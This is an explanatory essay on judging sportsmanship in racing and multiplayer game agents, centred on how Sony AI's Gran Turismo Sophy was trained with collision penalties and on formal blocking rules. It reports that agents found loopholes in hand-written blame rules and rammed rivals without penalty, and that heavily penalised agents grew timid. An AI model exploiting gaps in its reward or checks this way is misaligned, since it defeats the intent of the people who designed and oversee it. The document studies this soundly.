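# Judging sportsmanship and etiquette in racing and multiplayer game agents

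## Unwritten rules in games and who enforces them

Artificial agents now race against people in many video games, join their teams and build beside them in shared worlds. An agent can win such a game and still be a poor opponent or neighbour because it rams rivals off the road or tears down what other players have made. Sportsmanship means competing hard while respecting opponents and the accepted spirit of the game, beyond what the written rules demand. Etiquette is narrower and means the unwritten conventions of a particular game, such as leaving a rival room in a corner.

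The best documented case is Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that Sony AI built to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) report in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that Sophy won a head-to-head competition against four of the world's best players. They list etiquette as one of four skills a racer needs, along with car control, tactics and strategy, and they describe racing's sportsmanship rules as "highly refined, but imprecisely specified". That imprecision causes most of the difficulty in judging an agent's conduct.

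### What the rulebook covers

Philosophers call the rules that define a game constitutive rules. For example, soccer players other than the goalkeeper may not handle the ball, and without that rule they would be playing a different game. Regulative rules, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020), determine what happens after a breach, such as a free kick, a second serve in tennis, or disqualification from a sprint. Players also expect each other to follow unwritten conventions. *The True Nature of Cheating* (2008), an essay on sport, distinguishes formal rules, which an authorised governing body adopts and revises, from these informal rules, which usually have no such author.

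In a late lunge, a driver brakes far later than usual for a corner and dives to the inside of the car ahead. The constitutive rules of racing (complete the distance on the track, ahead of the others) allow the attempt. If he hits the other car, he may be penalized under a regulation against causing collisions. If the driver in front sees him coming and runs wide to avoid a crash, the lunge gains a place and the collision rule doesn't apply. Many drivers would still call the move dirty, because it worked only by forcing the rival to choose between giving way and crashing.

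A shared game such as Minecraft, where players build with blocks, gives a starker example. On an open server, any player can usually remove any block, so someone who wants bricks can take apart a neighbour's house while the neighbour is away. The software permits this, and there may be no written rule against it, but the neighbour has an obvious complaint. What the software allows is therefore poor evidence of what other players accept. This gap is wider in video games than in physical sports because the program itself enforces most of the constitutive rules. A golfer has to refrain from dropping the ball into the hole by hand, for example, while a golf video game has no button for it.

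The line between constitutive and regulative rules is not fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Graham McFee's example of a soccer player who handles the ball to stop a counterattack. One such foul earns a penalty and play goes on, but if players did it constantly, the game would become impossible or turn into a different one. Similarly, one driver's lunge is an incident, but if every driver lunged at every corner, the race would turn into a demolition derby, even if the stewards, the officials who judge incidents, punished each collision correctly.

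### The ethos of a game

Bernard Suits (1973) gave the classic account of games in terms of their rules, dividing game-playing into four elements: a goal, the means of reaching it, rules, and an attitude he called "lusory", from the Latin for game. The rules exclude the efficient ways of reaching the goal, and players accept this just so that there can be a game. In short, he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". For Suits, a person who would break the rules whenever she could do so unseen is not playing, even if the chance never arises. Keeping the rules for the sake of one's reputation or to win a sportsmanship award is not enough either.

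By that standard, a trained agent is hard to judge. If it keeps clear of other cars because it lost points for contact in training, it resembles the competitor who is after the award. People who assess agents mostly set attitude aside and look at conduct, which they can at least observe.

Suits's approach belongs to what philosophers of sport call formalism, the view that a game consists only of its written rules. Strict formalists hold that nobody can break a game's rules and still be playing it. A false start would then end the hundred metres, and a shot hit out would end a tennis match. Formalists answer that regulative rules restart play after a breach, but they struggle to explain norms that appear in no rulebook. Fred D'Agostino's "The Ethos of Games" (1981) addressed these norms, arguing that a game also has an ethos, a body of "unofficial, implicit conventions" that determine how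 the rules apply in concrete circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with soccer. When a player needs medical attention, the others put the ball out of play, though no written rule requires it, and a player who carried on would be rebuked. The ethos can also differ between matches with the same rulebook, since amateurs in a casual match often drop the offside rule, while professionals could not do without it.

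*Formalism Conventionalized* argues that the ethos need not replace Suits's definition. The definition survives the common objections, it argues, once it includes an account of the conventions that coordinate players, which pick out and adapt the rules in use. For judging agents, the difference between the two positions matters little, because on either one an agent that knows only the rulebook lacks something it needs.

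The more serious objection to D'Agostino is that an existing convention may be a bad one. If players' habits set the standard, then "never pass the ball to a black person" could be part of a game's ethos. William Morgan replied by distinguishing surface conventions, which solve recurring problems of coordination, from deep ones, such as the amateur ideal of playing for love of the game, which players can use to criticise the surface ones. Critics ask what justifies the deep conventions. The same problem arises when an agent learns etiquette in an online lobby where everyone shoves, because it will learn the local ethos correctly by learning to shove.

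Oliver Leaman (2012), a philosopher answering a reader's question about poor sportsmanship, gives a fairness argument for why an unwritten rule should bind players who never agreed to it. If everyone else plays as though the rules of sportsmanship hold and one player does not, that player gains an unfair advantage. The argument depends on players having different expectations, and Leaman had earlier defended cheating in games where all competitors recognise it as an option, since the unfairness then disappears. In racing, a late lunge succeeds because the rival expects drivers to brake at a sensible point. An agent that exploits this expectation without honouring it gains the same unfair advantage, whether or not it has any notion of fairness.

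### Sportsmanship at different levels of play

Philosophers agree that sportsmanship takes more than following the formal rules, but disagree about what else it requires. The usual starting point is James Keating's essay "Is Sportsmanship a Moral Category?" (1965), which distinguishes recreational sport from competitive "athletics". Sport aims at "pleasant diversion", so sportsmanship there means generosity, a constant effort to make the activity more enjoyable for everyone. Athletics aims at "honorable victory", and sportsmanship there means fairness, which Keating defines as the equal and impartial application of the rules. On this account, a driver in a casual race ought perhaps to let a nervous beginner take the corner, but in a championship that courtesy would be out of place and a hard pass within the rules would be acceptable.

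In *Competition and Fair Play*, Morgan pairs Keating's essay with one by Randolph Feezell, who rejected Keating's division and placed sportsmanship between taking the game too seriously and not taking it seriously enough. Robert Simon and colleagues also find the division too sharp, because a single contest can have elements of both kinds. They argue that a good sport does more than follow the rules and acts to protect the principles that make competition defensible. Their view is closer than Keating's to the goal of Sony's engineers, who wanted Sophy to be competitive while respecting norms no one had fully written down.

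Diana Abad argues that sportsmanship has four elements (fairness, equity, good form or honour, and the will to win), which can conflict, so a player has to balance them. An agent that never attempts a pass will cause very few collisions, but it isn't a good sport, because it shows no will to win. Any measure of conduct that ignores how hard an agent competes will therefore reward timid driving.

### Griefing and the problem of intent

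Griefing is deliberately spoiling the game for other players, for example by destroying their work or sabotaging a team. Zen of Design (2011), a game designer's blog, notes that people associate it most with massively multiplayer online games but that it can happen in nearly any multiplayer game. Some players in shooters kill their own teammates, and a player can spoil even a cooperative board game by refusing to help.

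Foo and Koivisto, in a passage reproduced on the aggregator site Grafiati, define griefing in online role-playing games as "play styles that disrupt another player's gaming experience, usually with specific intention". They count greed play, which benefits only the player who does it but is not intended to disrupt, as a subtle form of grief play. The technology writer Jamais Cascio puts more weight on motive. His examples of griefing include blocking passageways, attacking one's own team and deliberately crashing a vehicle into someone else's. He notes that many of these things also happen by accident, so "griefing is all about intent".

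Observers cannot see intent. A rear-end collision looks much the same on a replay whether the driver meant it, misjudged the braking point or lost the connection for half a second. Context also changes the meaning of an act. Killing other players is the goal of some games but unacceptable in others, and the text on Grafiati describes a player who sends a monster after someone rude or unskilled, which might be a lesson or griefing.

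Players also decide for themselves who counts as a griefer. In *The ‘White-eyed’ Player Culture*, Lin and Sun studied how players of online role-playing games in Taiwan come to label one another "white-eyed", the local term for grief players. Some are easy to recognise because they declare themselves griefers and organise into groups that openly rebel against the rules of the game. Whether other players get the label depends more on who is applying it. Jackson, writing on World of Warcraft, criticises existing concepts of griefing for classing every act as either griefing or not, with no allowance for how differently players perceive it.

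The test of intent barely works for artificial agents. An agent might take apart a neighbour's house because bricks raise its score. Its training need not refer to the neighbour at all, so its conduct is better described as greed play than as griefing in the strict sense, but the neighbour still loses the house. Requiring proof of malice will therefore excuse conduct that players would not tolerate, while judging by damage alone will condemn accidents along with sabotage.

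### Who does the enforcing

Small groups of players enforce their own conventions. The owner of a game or private server can stop inviting a person who spoils it. Public servers have no host who knows everyone, so their designers, as Zen of Design puts it, must find other solutions or "deputize themselves as wardens".

Gran Turismo Sport uses software to enforce driving etiquette. Kotaku Australia, a games news site, reported that players had to watch two videos on sportsmanship before they could race online. The videos covered weaving at the front of the pack, bumping, edging others off the track and braking too early or too late. The game then graded each driver's conduct with a letter, and players could set up races that excluded drivers below a chosen grade. Drivers who behaved badly enough in a short period temporarily became "ghosts", cars that others could pass through. The system's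 weakness was that contact between cars counted against both drivers, so a victim's grade could fall along with the culprit's. Kotaku's reporter tested the system by bumping cars in a few online matches, with inconclusive results. He could still find races, but the game removed him from a few without explanation.

Racing has long left questions of fault to stewards, officials who review incidents, usually on replay, and decide which drivers, if any, to penalise. In Gran Turismo, a penalty forces the car down to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track until the penalty ends. Wurman and colleagues explain that the job needs people because the rules on penalties are ambiguous and stewards consider a good deal of context, such as how the contact affected the immediate future of the cars involved. A light touch that may change nothing on a straight can make a driver lose control when turning into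 a corner.

Drivers accept a small amount of unintentional contact as normal, because they race within inches of each other at the limit of the tyres' grip, where a slight misjudgement can bring the cars together. If stewards penalised every touch, the safe choice would be to stay well back, and there would be little overtaking. Stewards call a contact or accident a racing incident when they hold no driver mainly at fault. Their verdicts are subjective and drivers dispute them, but unlike a contact counter, a steward can decide that nobody was to blame for a collision.

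Officials sometimes have to go beyond the rulebook. In an 1887 baseball match between Louisville and Brooklyn, the Louisville player Reddy Mack crossed home plate and then obstructed the Brooklyn catcher so that a teammate could score. The rules barred only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack was no longer a runner once he had scored. The umpire called the teammate out anyway. The philosopher John Russell defends the decision because a literal reading would have turned baseball into wrestling, and the authorities later changed the rule to match. An agent that searches thousands of hours of play for whatever scores best could easily find similar gaps, and fixed rules don't allow for the kind of judgment the umpire used to close this one.

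### How agents learn to play

Engineers make most game-playing agents by reinforcement learning. The agent has a policy, the function that maps what it observes to what it does, and at the start the policy is close to random. As the agent plays, a reward function scores each moment, for instance with points for progress along the track and deductions for hitting a wall. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total

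$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent has no other source of manners than this total. If a contact costs $c$ points, and a lunge gains $g$ points on average but ends in contact with probability $p$, the policy that maximises reward lunges whenever $g > pc$. A penalty set this way works as a price.

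Self-play means training an agent against copies of itself, so that its opponents improve as it does. Its weakness in racing is that the copies share habits. Wurman and colleagues give the example of a human who brakes a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. An agent that has only followed its own copies does not anticipate this, runs into the back of the human's car and takes the penalty. In racing, unlike in chess or Go, one player's mistake can get another player penalized, and part of good conduct is allowing for other people's mistakes.

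Imitation learning trains a policy on records of human play. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the policy is trained to predict what people did in the situations they faced. Nobody has to write a reward function, and the hope is that the policy learns the players' skill and whatever etiquette they followed.

Researchers have taken four approaches to good conduct in agents. Some penalise contact or other bad behaviour during training. Others write etiquette as formal rules that a computer can check. A third group relies on human judges, such as stewards, who consider each incident in context. A fourth has agents learn conduct from people, either by copying what they do or by responding to the punishments and exclusions that players use to mark behaviour as unacceptable.

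## Teaching Gran Turismo Sophy fair racing through penalties

Engineers deduct points for contact and other dirty driving during training, expecting the best-scoring way to race to become a clean one. They do not have to define a fair pass. Wurman and colleagues see a similar advantage in using reinforcement learning for overtaking, because the agent discovers how and when to overtake by trial and error and engineers need not program it.

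It was difficult to penalize the right driver for a collision. Ten times a second, Sophy received the positions, velocities and accelerations of the cars around it, together with a flag that came on when it touched one of them. The flag came on whether Sophy had hit a rival or a rival had hit Sophy. The researchers had no other way to determine fault. Alisa Devlic, one of them, recalls in Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) that they had neither precisely defined rules nor a dataset to learn from.

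An earlier project in the same game simply did without that information. Song, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, paid an agent for progress along the track and for gaining ground on nearby cars. Whenever it touched another car, they deducted

$$c_c\,\rho_c\,|v_t|^2,$$

where $\rho_c$ is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, $v_t$ is the agent's own velocity, and $c_c$ is a weight. They set the weight at 0.005 and, for one of three agents, doubled it to 0.01 in the last stage of training. The agents learned to drive fast on an empty track first and met a single opponent, driven by the game's built-in AI, only afterwards. In a test with five cars starting 50 metres ahead, they overtook about as well as an expert human.

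This formula has two flaws as a measure of sportsmanship. It penalizes a car even when another car runs into it, and it uses the agent's own speed, so a gentle brush at 200 km/h brings a far larger penalty than a shove in a slow hairpin. These flaws may not have mattered much against the built-in AI, which follows a fixed line and lapped nearly seven seconds slower than an agent trained to race alone, but Sophy was going to race the best human players in the world.

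### Agents that gave way too easily

Sophy's first reward functions also penalized the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. The team tested the resulting agents against some of the strongest drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes agents that braked while a rival was passing them, or that gave way as soon as one came near. The engineers feared that opponents in a real competition would notice and exploit this.

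A little arithmetic shows where the timidity came from. Suppose that staying beside a rival through a corner is worth $g$ points, that the agent's own error leads to contact with probability $p_a$, and that the rival's error does so with probability $p_r$. If only contact that is the agent's fault costs $c$ points, the agent should stay whenever $g > p_a c$. If every contact costs $c$ points, it should stay only when

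$$g > (p_a + p_r)\,c.$$

The extra $p_r c$ penalizes the agent for other drivers' mistakes, and the agent can reduce it most reliably by staying away from them. Raising $c$ makes the problem worse, as the team showed by training an agent with very large collision penalties. When it raced against humans or the built-in AI, it pulled off to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove on alone.

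### Attempts to compute blame

The obvious remedy was to penalize Sophy only for collisions it caused. The team explored training a classifier to predict from collision data which car, if any, was to blame, but Sony AI did not have enough collisions that people had already labelled with a verdict. Labelling takes a lot of work because somebody has to watch each replay and judge it in context.

The engineers then wrote penalty rules by hand, drawing on the few labelled cases they had and on conversations with esports stewards. In every version they tried, the agent found a way to hit opponents without being penalised. Wurman and colleagues report that when the team tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive.

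A more accurate rule for assigning blame can produce worse driving. Accuracy here means agreeing with stewards about the collisions on hand, but an agent has thousands of hours of training in which to find other kinds. For example, a rule that blames whichever car is behind will be right about most collisions between people, but an agent trained under it can pull alongside a rival, get its nose in front and turn across him without being penalised. If a rule misjudges one unusual type of collision in a hundred, an agent with enough practice may come to specialise in that type. The rewards also give it a reason to cause such collisions, since Sophy earned points for gaining ground on nearby cars and a rival who has just spun off loses a lot of ground.

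### The test before the July race

Just over a week before Sophy's first public race against top human drivers on 2 July 2021, the team ran its latest agents against some of Polyphony Digital's best racers. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked passing attempts too aggressively. The feedback was that in the real event they would be "thrown out for poor sportsmanship". Sony AI attributes this behavior to loopholes in its hand-written rules.

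In its 2026 retelling, Sony AI says the agents crashed into opponents "on purpose". This is accurate in that the crashes were not failures of car control. Training had favoured them because they gained ground without a penalty. But the phrase misleads if it suggests malice, or even a decision to break a known rule. Nothing in the reward function referred to harming a rival, and stewards' verdicts were not used in training. A human who rams another car knows how stewards will judge it, but Sophy had only the team's stand-in for the stewards, and the crashes were acceptable by that standard.

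The engineers revised the reward function, trained a new batch of agents and tested them to pick the best. They probably had time for only one attempt, because training a policy to drive in traffic took between 7 and 12 days in the setup that Wurman and colleagues describe. The new agents finished the July event without being disqualified, but the human team won.

If anything, the correction went too far. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published for the Sophy article, which contains the referees' reports and the authors' replies, the team describes the July agent as timid around other cars. On the Sarthe track, the circuit of the 24 Hours of Le Mans, it once slowed down and moved over to let the human driver Tomoaki Yamanaka pass. Earlier agents had been too rough to enter the race, and the main change the team made between those agents and the July one was to the collision penalty.

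### The reward function

Sophy's reward was a hand-tuned weighted sum of eight components. Four covered the agent's own driving. It earned points for each metre of progress along the track's centre line and lost points for leaving the track, hitting a wall or letting the tyres slip sideways. The other four were a passing bonus and three penalties for collisions with other cars. The weights differed from track to track.

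The passing bonus pays Sophy for the ground it gains on each opponent nearby:

$$R_{\text{pass}} = \sum_i (d_i - d'_i)\,\max\big(\mathbf{1}(d_i),\, \mathbf{1}(d'_i)\big).$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance along the track from Sophy to opponent $i$, positive if the opponent is ahead, and $d'_i$ is the same distance a tenth of a second later. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the opponent is at most 20 metres behind or 40 metres in front, and 0 otherwise. The team added this term because an agent behind a fast rival had learned to follow it, collecting points for progress without risking a crash. The bonus is symmetric, so Sophy loses points at the same rate when a rival gains on it. It therefore earns nothing overall by letting a car through and overtaking it again, and it has a reason to defend its position. However, Sophy earns the same bonus when it gains ground by knocking a rival off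 the road, so the collision penalties have to outweigh it.

The simplest of them is the any-collision penalty,

$$R_{\text{any}} = -\max_i k_i,$$

where $k_i$ is 1 if Sophy is in a collision with opponent $i$ and 0 if it isn't. Hitting two cars at once costs the same as hitting one. The program computes the reward for every step of a tenth of a second, so leaning on a rival for a full second should cost about ten times as much as a tap, provided the contact flag stays on.

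The rear-end penalty adds a charge for hitting a car in front:

$$R_{\text{rear}} = -\sum_i k_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{opponent } i \text{ is ahead}]\;\lVert v - v_i\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ and $v_i$ are the velocities of the two cars. Because the difference in velocity is squared, running into a car at 20 km/h more than its own speed costs sixteen times as much as running into it at 5 km/h more. This is a better guide to harm than the agent's own speed, which Song and colleagues had used. Stewards often penalised this kind of contact, since a bump from behind easily makes the car in front lose control. The squared term did cause a technical problem, as it could produce penalties large enough to destabilise training, and the engineers had to cap the size of the updates that followed from them.

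The team used the third term, the unsporting-collision penalty, only at Sarthe, where the cars could exceed 300 km/h. Simply raising the any-collision penalty there had made the agent very timid. The extra term is

$$R_{\text{unsporting}} = -\max_i u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is 1 if Sophy rear-ends or sideswipes opponent $i$ on a straight, or collides with it in a curve, unless the opponent caused the collision in the curve by hitting Sophy from behind. It is a blame rule, and a crude one. If a rival turns into Sophy in the middle of a corner, Sophy still pays.

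The formulas imply the following charges for five typical incidents at Sarthe.

| Incident | Any-collision | Rear-end | Unsporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophy hits the car ahead on a straight | yes | yes | yes |
| Sophy sideswipes a rival on a straight | yes | only if the rival is ahead | yes |
| A rival turns into Sophy in a corner | yes | only if the rival is ahead | yes |
| A rival hits Sophy from behind | yes | no | no |
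| Sophy lunges and the rival runs wide, without contact | no | no | no |

The last row is the dirty lunge, which drivers condemn even though it breaks no collision rule. Sophy's reward doesn't penalize it. The reward also doesn't penalize aggressive blocking, the test drivers' other complaint in June, unless it leads to contact, and the passing bonus encourages it. Any restraint Sophy shows in these situations comes indirectly, from the risk that the other driver won't yield.

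The penalties also work over a short span of time. Wurman and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.9896, and Sophy acts ten times a second, so a point that arrives ten seconds from now counts for about a third of its value and a point a minute away for about 0.2 per cent. J. Christian Gerdes, who works on automated race cars, wrote in his signed referee's reports that experienced racers often follow a car for a while and plan a pass over several corners, and that a reward for passing over such a short horizon does not teach this. The same limit applies to etiquette. A driver might leave room now because he will have to race the same person for another six laps, but Sophy's training gives almost no weight to benefits that far away.

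### Why a small charge for any contact was enough

Sony AI credits the any-collision penalty with closing the loopholes. The hand-written rules left some collisions unpenalized, and training steered the agent towards those. The any-collision penalty applies to every contact, no matter how the other rules assign the blame.

The penalty for contact has to be large enough to discourage ramming and small enough to keep close racing worthwhile. Both are possible because ramming nearly always involves contact and a careful pass rarely does. Suppose, for illustration, that a pass is worth 10 points, that pushing a rival aside always involves contact, and that a careful pass ends in contact 5 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 12 points, pushing loses 2 points on average and a careful pass gains 9.4. With a penalty of 300 points, a careful pass loses 5 points on average, so the agent stops trying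 to pass. In this example, any penalty between 10 and 200 points produces an agent that passes cleanly.

The two selective penalties add further punishment for the worst contacts. Sophy never receives them when a rival hits it from behind, so they discourage it from driving near other cars much less than a larger penalty for any collision would.

The any-collision penalty made Sophy timid in the early tests but left it competitive in October. Sony AI attributes the difference to better driving around other cars and better training opponents. In the example above, if practice reduces the risk of contact in a careful pass from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the agent will keep passing with penalties of up to 1,000 points instead of 200. Engineers therefore cannot set the penalty once and keep it, because the right value depends on how well the agent drives, which changes during training.

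Part of the improvement in driving came from how the engineers encoded nearby cars for the neural network. They first imitated a laser scanner, casting up to two dozen rays from the car and recording the distance to the nearest opponent along each. Cars could go undetected between the rays, and the agent couldn't tell from distance alone whether the car ahead was slowing down. A grid around the car carried more information, but it hid one car when two shared a cell, and its output jumped whenever an opponent crossed a cell boundary. The team settled on two lists, one of cars ahead and one of cars behind, sorted from nearest to farthest. The lists gave Sophy the velocity of every car within 60 metres in front (75 at Sarthe) and 20 metres behind.

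Sony AI illustrates the result with a moment from the October race in which an opponent runs alongside Sophy on a straight. When Sophy is moved closer to the other car in the data, its highest-valued action stays almost the same, which is to keep going straight. Only the value of steering into the opponent drops sharply. An agent that simply avoided other cars would have moved away.

Sony's researchers kept this combination in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025), whose agent drives from camera images and receives a fixed penalty for any contact plus a further one that depends on the difference in speed. This suggests the design isn't specific to one agent, although both agents come from much the same group and race in the same series of games.

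### Opponents and the limits of self-play

The risk of contact depends on the other driver as much as on the agent, so the choice of training opponents affects the agent's conduct even when the reward function stays the same. Many game-playing systems train by self-play, against copies of themselves. This was inadequate for Sophy, mainly because its copies did not prepare it for people who brake early for a corner.

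Besides braking earlier than copies of Sophy, people react more slowly and see less of what is behind them. Sophy needs 23 to 30 milliseconds to take in information and compute a response, while a commonly quoted figure for professional athletes is 200 to 250. At 300 km/h a car covers about 17 metres in 200 milliseconds, so a sudden move that another Sophy could avoid may leave a person no time to respond. Sophy also perceives the cars behind it as clearly as those in front, while people rely on mirrors or press a button to look behind. Wurman and colleagues point out that Sophy never practised against opponents with restricted vision, so it did not learn to exploit human blind spots. By the same reasoning, it had no chance to learn to leave extra room for drivers who couldn't see it.

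Self-play also limits what an agent gets to practise, which Wurman and colleagues call the exposure problem. To learn the slingshot pass, in which a car follows closely behind another to reduce air resistance and then pulls out to overtake, Sophy needs an opponent at the right distance on a long straight. This may happen only a few times in a race or not at all. If that opponent always drives on the right, Sophy learns to pass only on the left. The team consulted a retired Gran Turismo competitor, identified a few situations likely to decide a race on each track, and started many training runs from variations of them. In some of these, simple controllers steered the opponents along lines the engineers chose, so Sophy met cars on both sides of the road.

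In the rest of its training, Sophy raced a mixture of the built-in AI and agents saved from earlier experiments. The engineers picked these earlier agents by hand and included only reasonably well-behaved ones. The opponents' skill also mattered. In the July race, Sophy tried to pass Yamanaka on the outside at the end of a straight, a move that Gerdes could not imagine a human driver attempting, and Yamanaka defended easily. According to the reply in the *Peer Review File*, the July version had trained against opponents slightly worse than the human drivers, and such a pass might well have worked against those weaker opponents.

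### Removing penalties and changing opponents

Wurman and colleagues tested both ingredients by ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system and retraining it to measure that part's effect. Each retrained agent raced at Sarthe as a team of four cars against four copies of the Sophy that had won the October rematch. Each result is an average over ten seven-lap races. First through eighth place earn 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, or 39 in all, so a team that scores 19.5 has tied. The researchers plotted this score against "questionable collisions", an automatic count of contacts that might have drawn a penalty.

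The first experiment compared the full reward function with one that lacked the any-collision penalty and one that lacked all three collision penalties. The agents became notably more aggressive as penalties were removed, and test drivers and stewards judged every version except the full one much too unsportsmanlike. The version that lacked only the any-collision penalty was still penalized for rear-ending opponents and for collisions that met the unsporting rule, the two cases in which the team was most confident about blame, but it drove badly anyway. This is the best evidence for the explanation that rules covering only certain collisions miss some unsporting driving.

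The experiment doesn't show how much the selective penalties helped, because it didn't include an agent trained with only the any-collision penalty. The only evidence on this point is the team's report, given without figures, that raising the any-collision penalty at Sarthe produced timid driving.

The second experiment varied the opponents and left the reward unchanged. Sony AI trained five agents from scratch against each of three populations:

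- **The mixed population**, the built-in AI together with well-behaved earlier agents, gave the best results on both measures, with higher team scores and fewer questionable collisions than the alternatives.
- **The built-in AI alone** gave middling team scores and many collisions. Sony AI blames the lack of variety in the opponents' behaviour, which left the agents unprepared for any other kind of driver.
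- **Aggressive opponents**, earlier agents that were prone to cause accidents, produced agents that were not very competitive.

Sony AI compares what happened to the last group to "learned helplessness". The agents had learned that being near another car usually ended in a collision, so they avoided other cars. Aggressive opponents raise $p_r$, the chance that the rival causes contact, and a penalty that applies regardless of fault penalizes Sophy for that contact. Bullied agents under the same reward function ended up resembling the early agents with excessive penalties. So nobody can predict an agent's behavior from its reward function alone, even when the function is public and simple.

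The scale on the penalty chart runs to 120 questionable collisions, compared with 50 on the opponents chart. This suggests that removing penalties did more harm than choosing bad opponents, though chart scales are only a rough guide. A separate test shows how much the pressure to compete depends on the passing bonus. Agents trained without the bonus averaged 14.88 points against a slightly weaker version of Sophy, while the complete system averaged 19.73.

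The first draft had three training runs per condition, which one referee called far too few, suggesting eight to sixteen. The team managed five, explaining that each run took more than ten days of computing and that they could not reach the level of confidence everyone would like. The differences in conduct appear large enough to hold despite the small number of runs, particularly as human judges agreed about the effect of removing penalties. A more basic limit is that the opponents in these races were copies of Sophy, which are fast, predictable and fairly polite. Human drivers are a harder test, but the team could not race top players often enough to run ablations against them.

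### What the penalties left to people

One referee's objection bears on whether penalties can teach good conduct. The referee thought the authors spent many paragraphs on etiquette when they seemed to mean only that certain collisions weren't allowed, and advised them to say so and cut the rest. The authors answered that some collisions are allowed, that the criteria are imprecise and depend on context, and that an agent penalised too strongly becomes too cautious to pass. The authors are right about what stewards expect of a driver, but the referee's description fits the reward function, whose only terms involving other drivers are for distance gained on them and contact with them.

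Another referee objected that human expertise had gone into almost every part of the system, including the features, the rewards, the training courses, the opponents and the choice of the final policy. The researchers agreed but wrote that human judgement was necessary because the objective included an imprecisely specified idea of sportsmanship and because people race differently from the agents used in training. The penalties changed how Sophy drove, but people had to watch it drive to find out whether the penalties were right. This process was slow because each experiment used 10 to 20 PlayStations for 7 to 12 days. Sony researchers have since tried having language models write the reward function instead.

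At Sarthe, all eight cars accelerate from a standstill and almost immediately reach a tight chicane, a quick left-right sequence of bends. Eight copies of Sophy could get through fairly smoothly, but with human drivers in the pack the start was always chaotic and the cars bumped each other a good deal. The engineers tried many variations of the reward function before they found an agent whose starts the test drivers accepted and which did not lose too many places. In October they used that policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one, because no single set of penalties had produced the manners they wanted both at the start and in the rest of the race.

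The final chicane at Sarthe was even harder. The team doubled the penalty for leaving the track there and withheld the passing bonus to stop Sophy from cutting the corner to gain a place. Sophy still sometimes tried to pass in the chicane and got a penalty, although it could easily have overtaken later in the race. A larger penalty makes a bad move rarer, but the agent will keep making the move as long as it expects to gain from it.

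Even after training had converged, Sophy's policies kept varying, with one slightly better at the slipstream pass and the next slightly worse in the chicane. The last policy was usually not the best, so the team saved thousands of them and filtered them by lap time, time off the track and collisions. A committee then reviewed rankings, plots and videos to pick the policies that seemed most competitive and best behaved, and raced those against each other. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced against the few that remained and gave their opinions before the team made its final choice.

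## Writing racing etiquette as formal rules

Engineers can write rules that define a fair move precisely enough for a program to check it from the cars' positions and speeds, instead of tuning penalties and watching how an agent races. An agent can then use these rules when it plans, and anyone with a recording of the race can check the verdict afterwards. The rules can also cover conduct without contact, such as aggressive blocking.

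*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) formalizes two conventions that limit how a driver may defend a position. The one-motion rule lets a defender move sideways only once to block the car behind. The enough-space rule forbids a defender from cutting across an attacker who is already passing along the edge of the track.

### Defining a block

The definitions cover two cars, a defender $D$ in front and an attacker $A$ behind. At time step $\tau$, $d_\tau$ is a car's distance along the track's centre line, $e_\tau$ is its sideways distance from that line, and $v_\tau$ is its speed. Both rules use a function that equals 1 when the defender is in the attacker's way and 0 otherwise:

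$$\text{Block}_\tau = 1 \iff d^D_\tau > d^A_\tau \;\text{ and }\; |e^D_\tau - e^A_\tau| \le W_{\text{car}},$$

where $W_{\text{car}}$ is the width of a car. In words, the defender is ahead and the two cars overlap sideways, so the attacker cannot drive straight past.

A defender violates the one-motion rule if Block takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1 at four moments $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \tau_3 < \tau_4$. This means the attacker had a clear path, lost it, found another and lost that one too.

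A defender violates the enough-space rule if there are two moments $\tau_1 < \tau_2$ such that

$$\text{Block}_{\tau_1} = 0,\quad v^A_{\tau_1} - v^D_{\tau_1} > \Delta v,\quad \tfrac{1}{2}W_{\text{track}} - |e^A_{\tau_1}| \le W_{\text{car}},\quad \text{Block}_{\tau_2} = 1.$$

So the attacker starts with a clear path, is more than $\Delta v$ faster than the defender and has its centre within a car's width of the track edge, and later the defender is in front of it. The simulations used a $\Delta v$ of 1.5 m/s, a track 5.8 m wide and cars 1.8 m wide. With these numbers, the rule protects an attacker whose centre is at least 1.1 m from the centre line. The simulated cars aimed for lines 1 m from the centre line, so an attacker exactly on its line would miss protection by 10 cm, which a steward would hardly notice.

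### Planning with the rules

Both rules give a yes-or-no result for a whole stretch of driving. Optimisers that improve a trajectory in small steps can't use this result, because a slightly better trajectory usually gets the same one. Huang and colleagues therefore split the planning into two levels.

The upper level is a game about intentions. The cars take turns to choose which line to aim for, 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right of the centre line, for three rounds. That makes six choices and 64 possible sequences. The planner explores them with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a promising branch, adds an untried choice, plays out the rest at random and credits the result to every choice along the way. At each point it picks the choice $a$ with the highest value of

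$$\frac{Q_a}{N_a} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_a}},$$

where $Q_a$ is the total payoff from $a$ so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$, and $N$ is the number of times it has reached this point. The average payoff favours choices that have worked well, while the square root favours neglected ones. When the search ends, the car takes the choice it tried most often.

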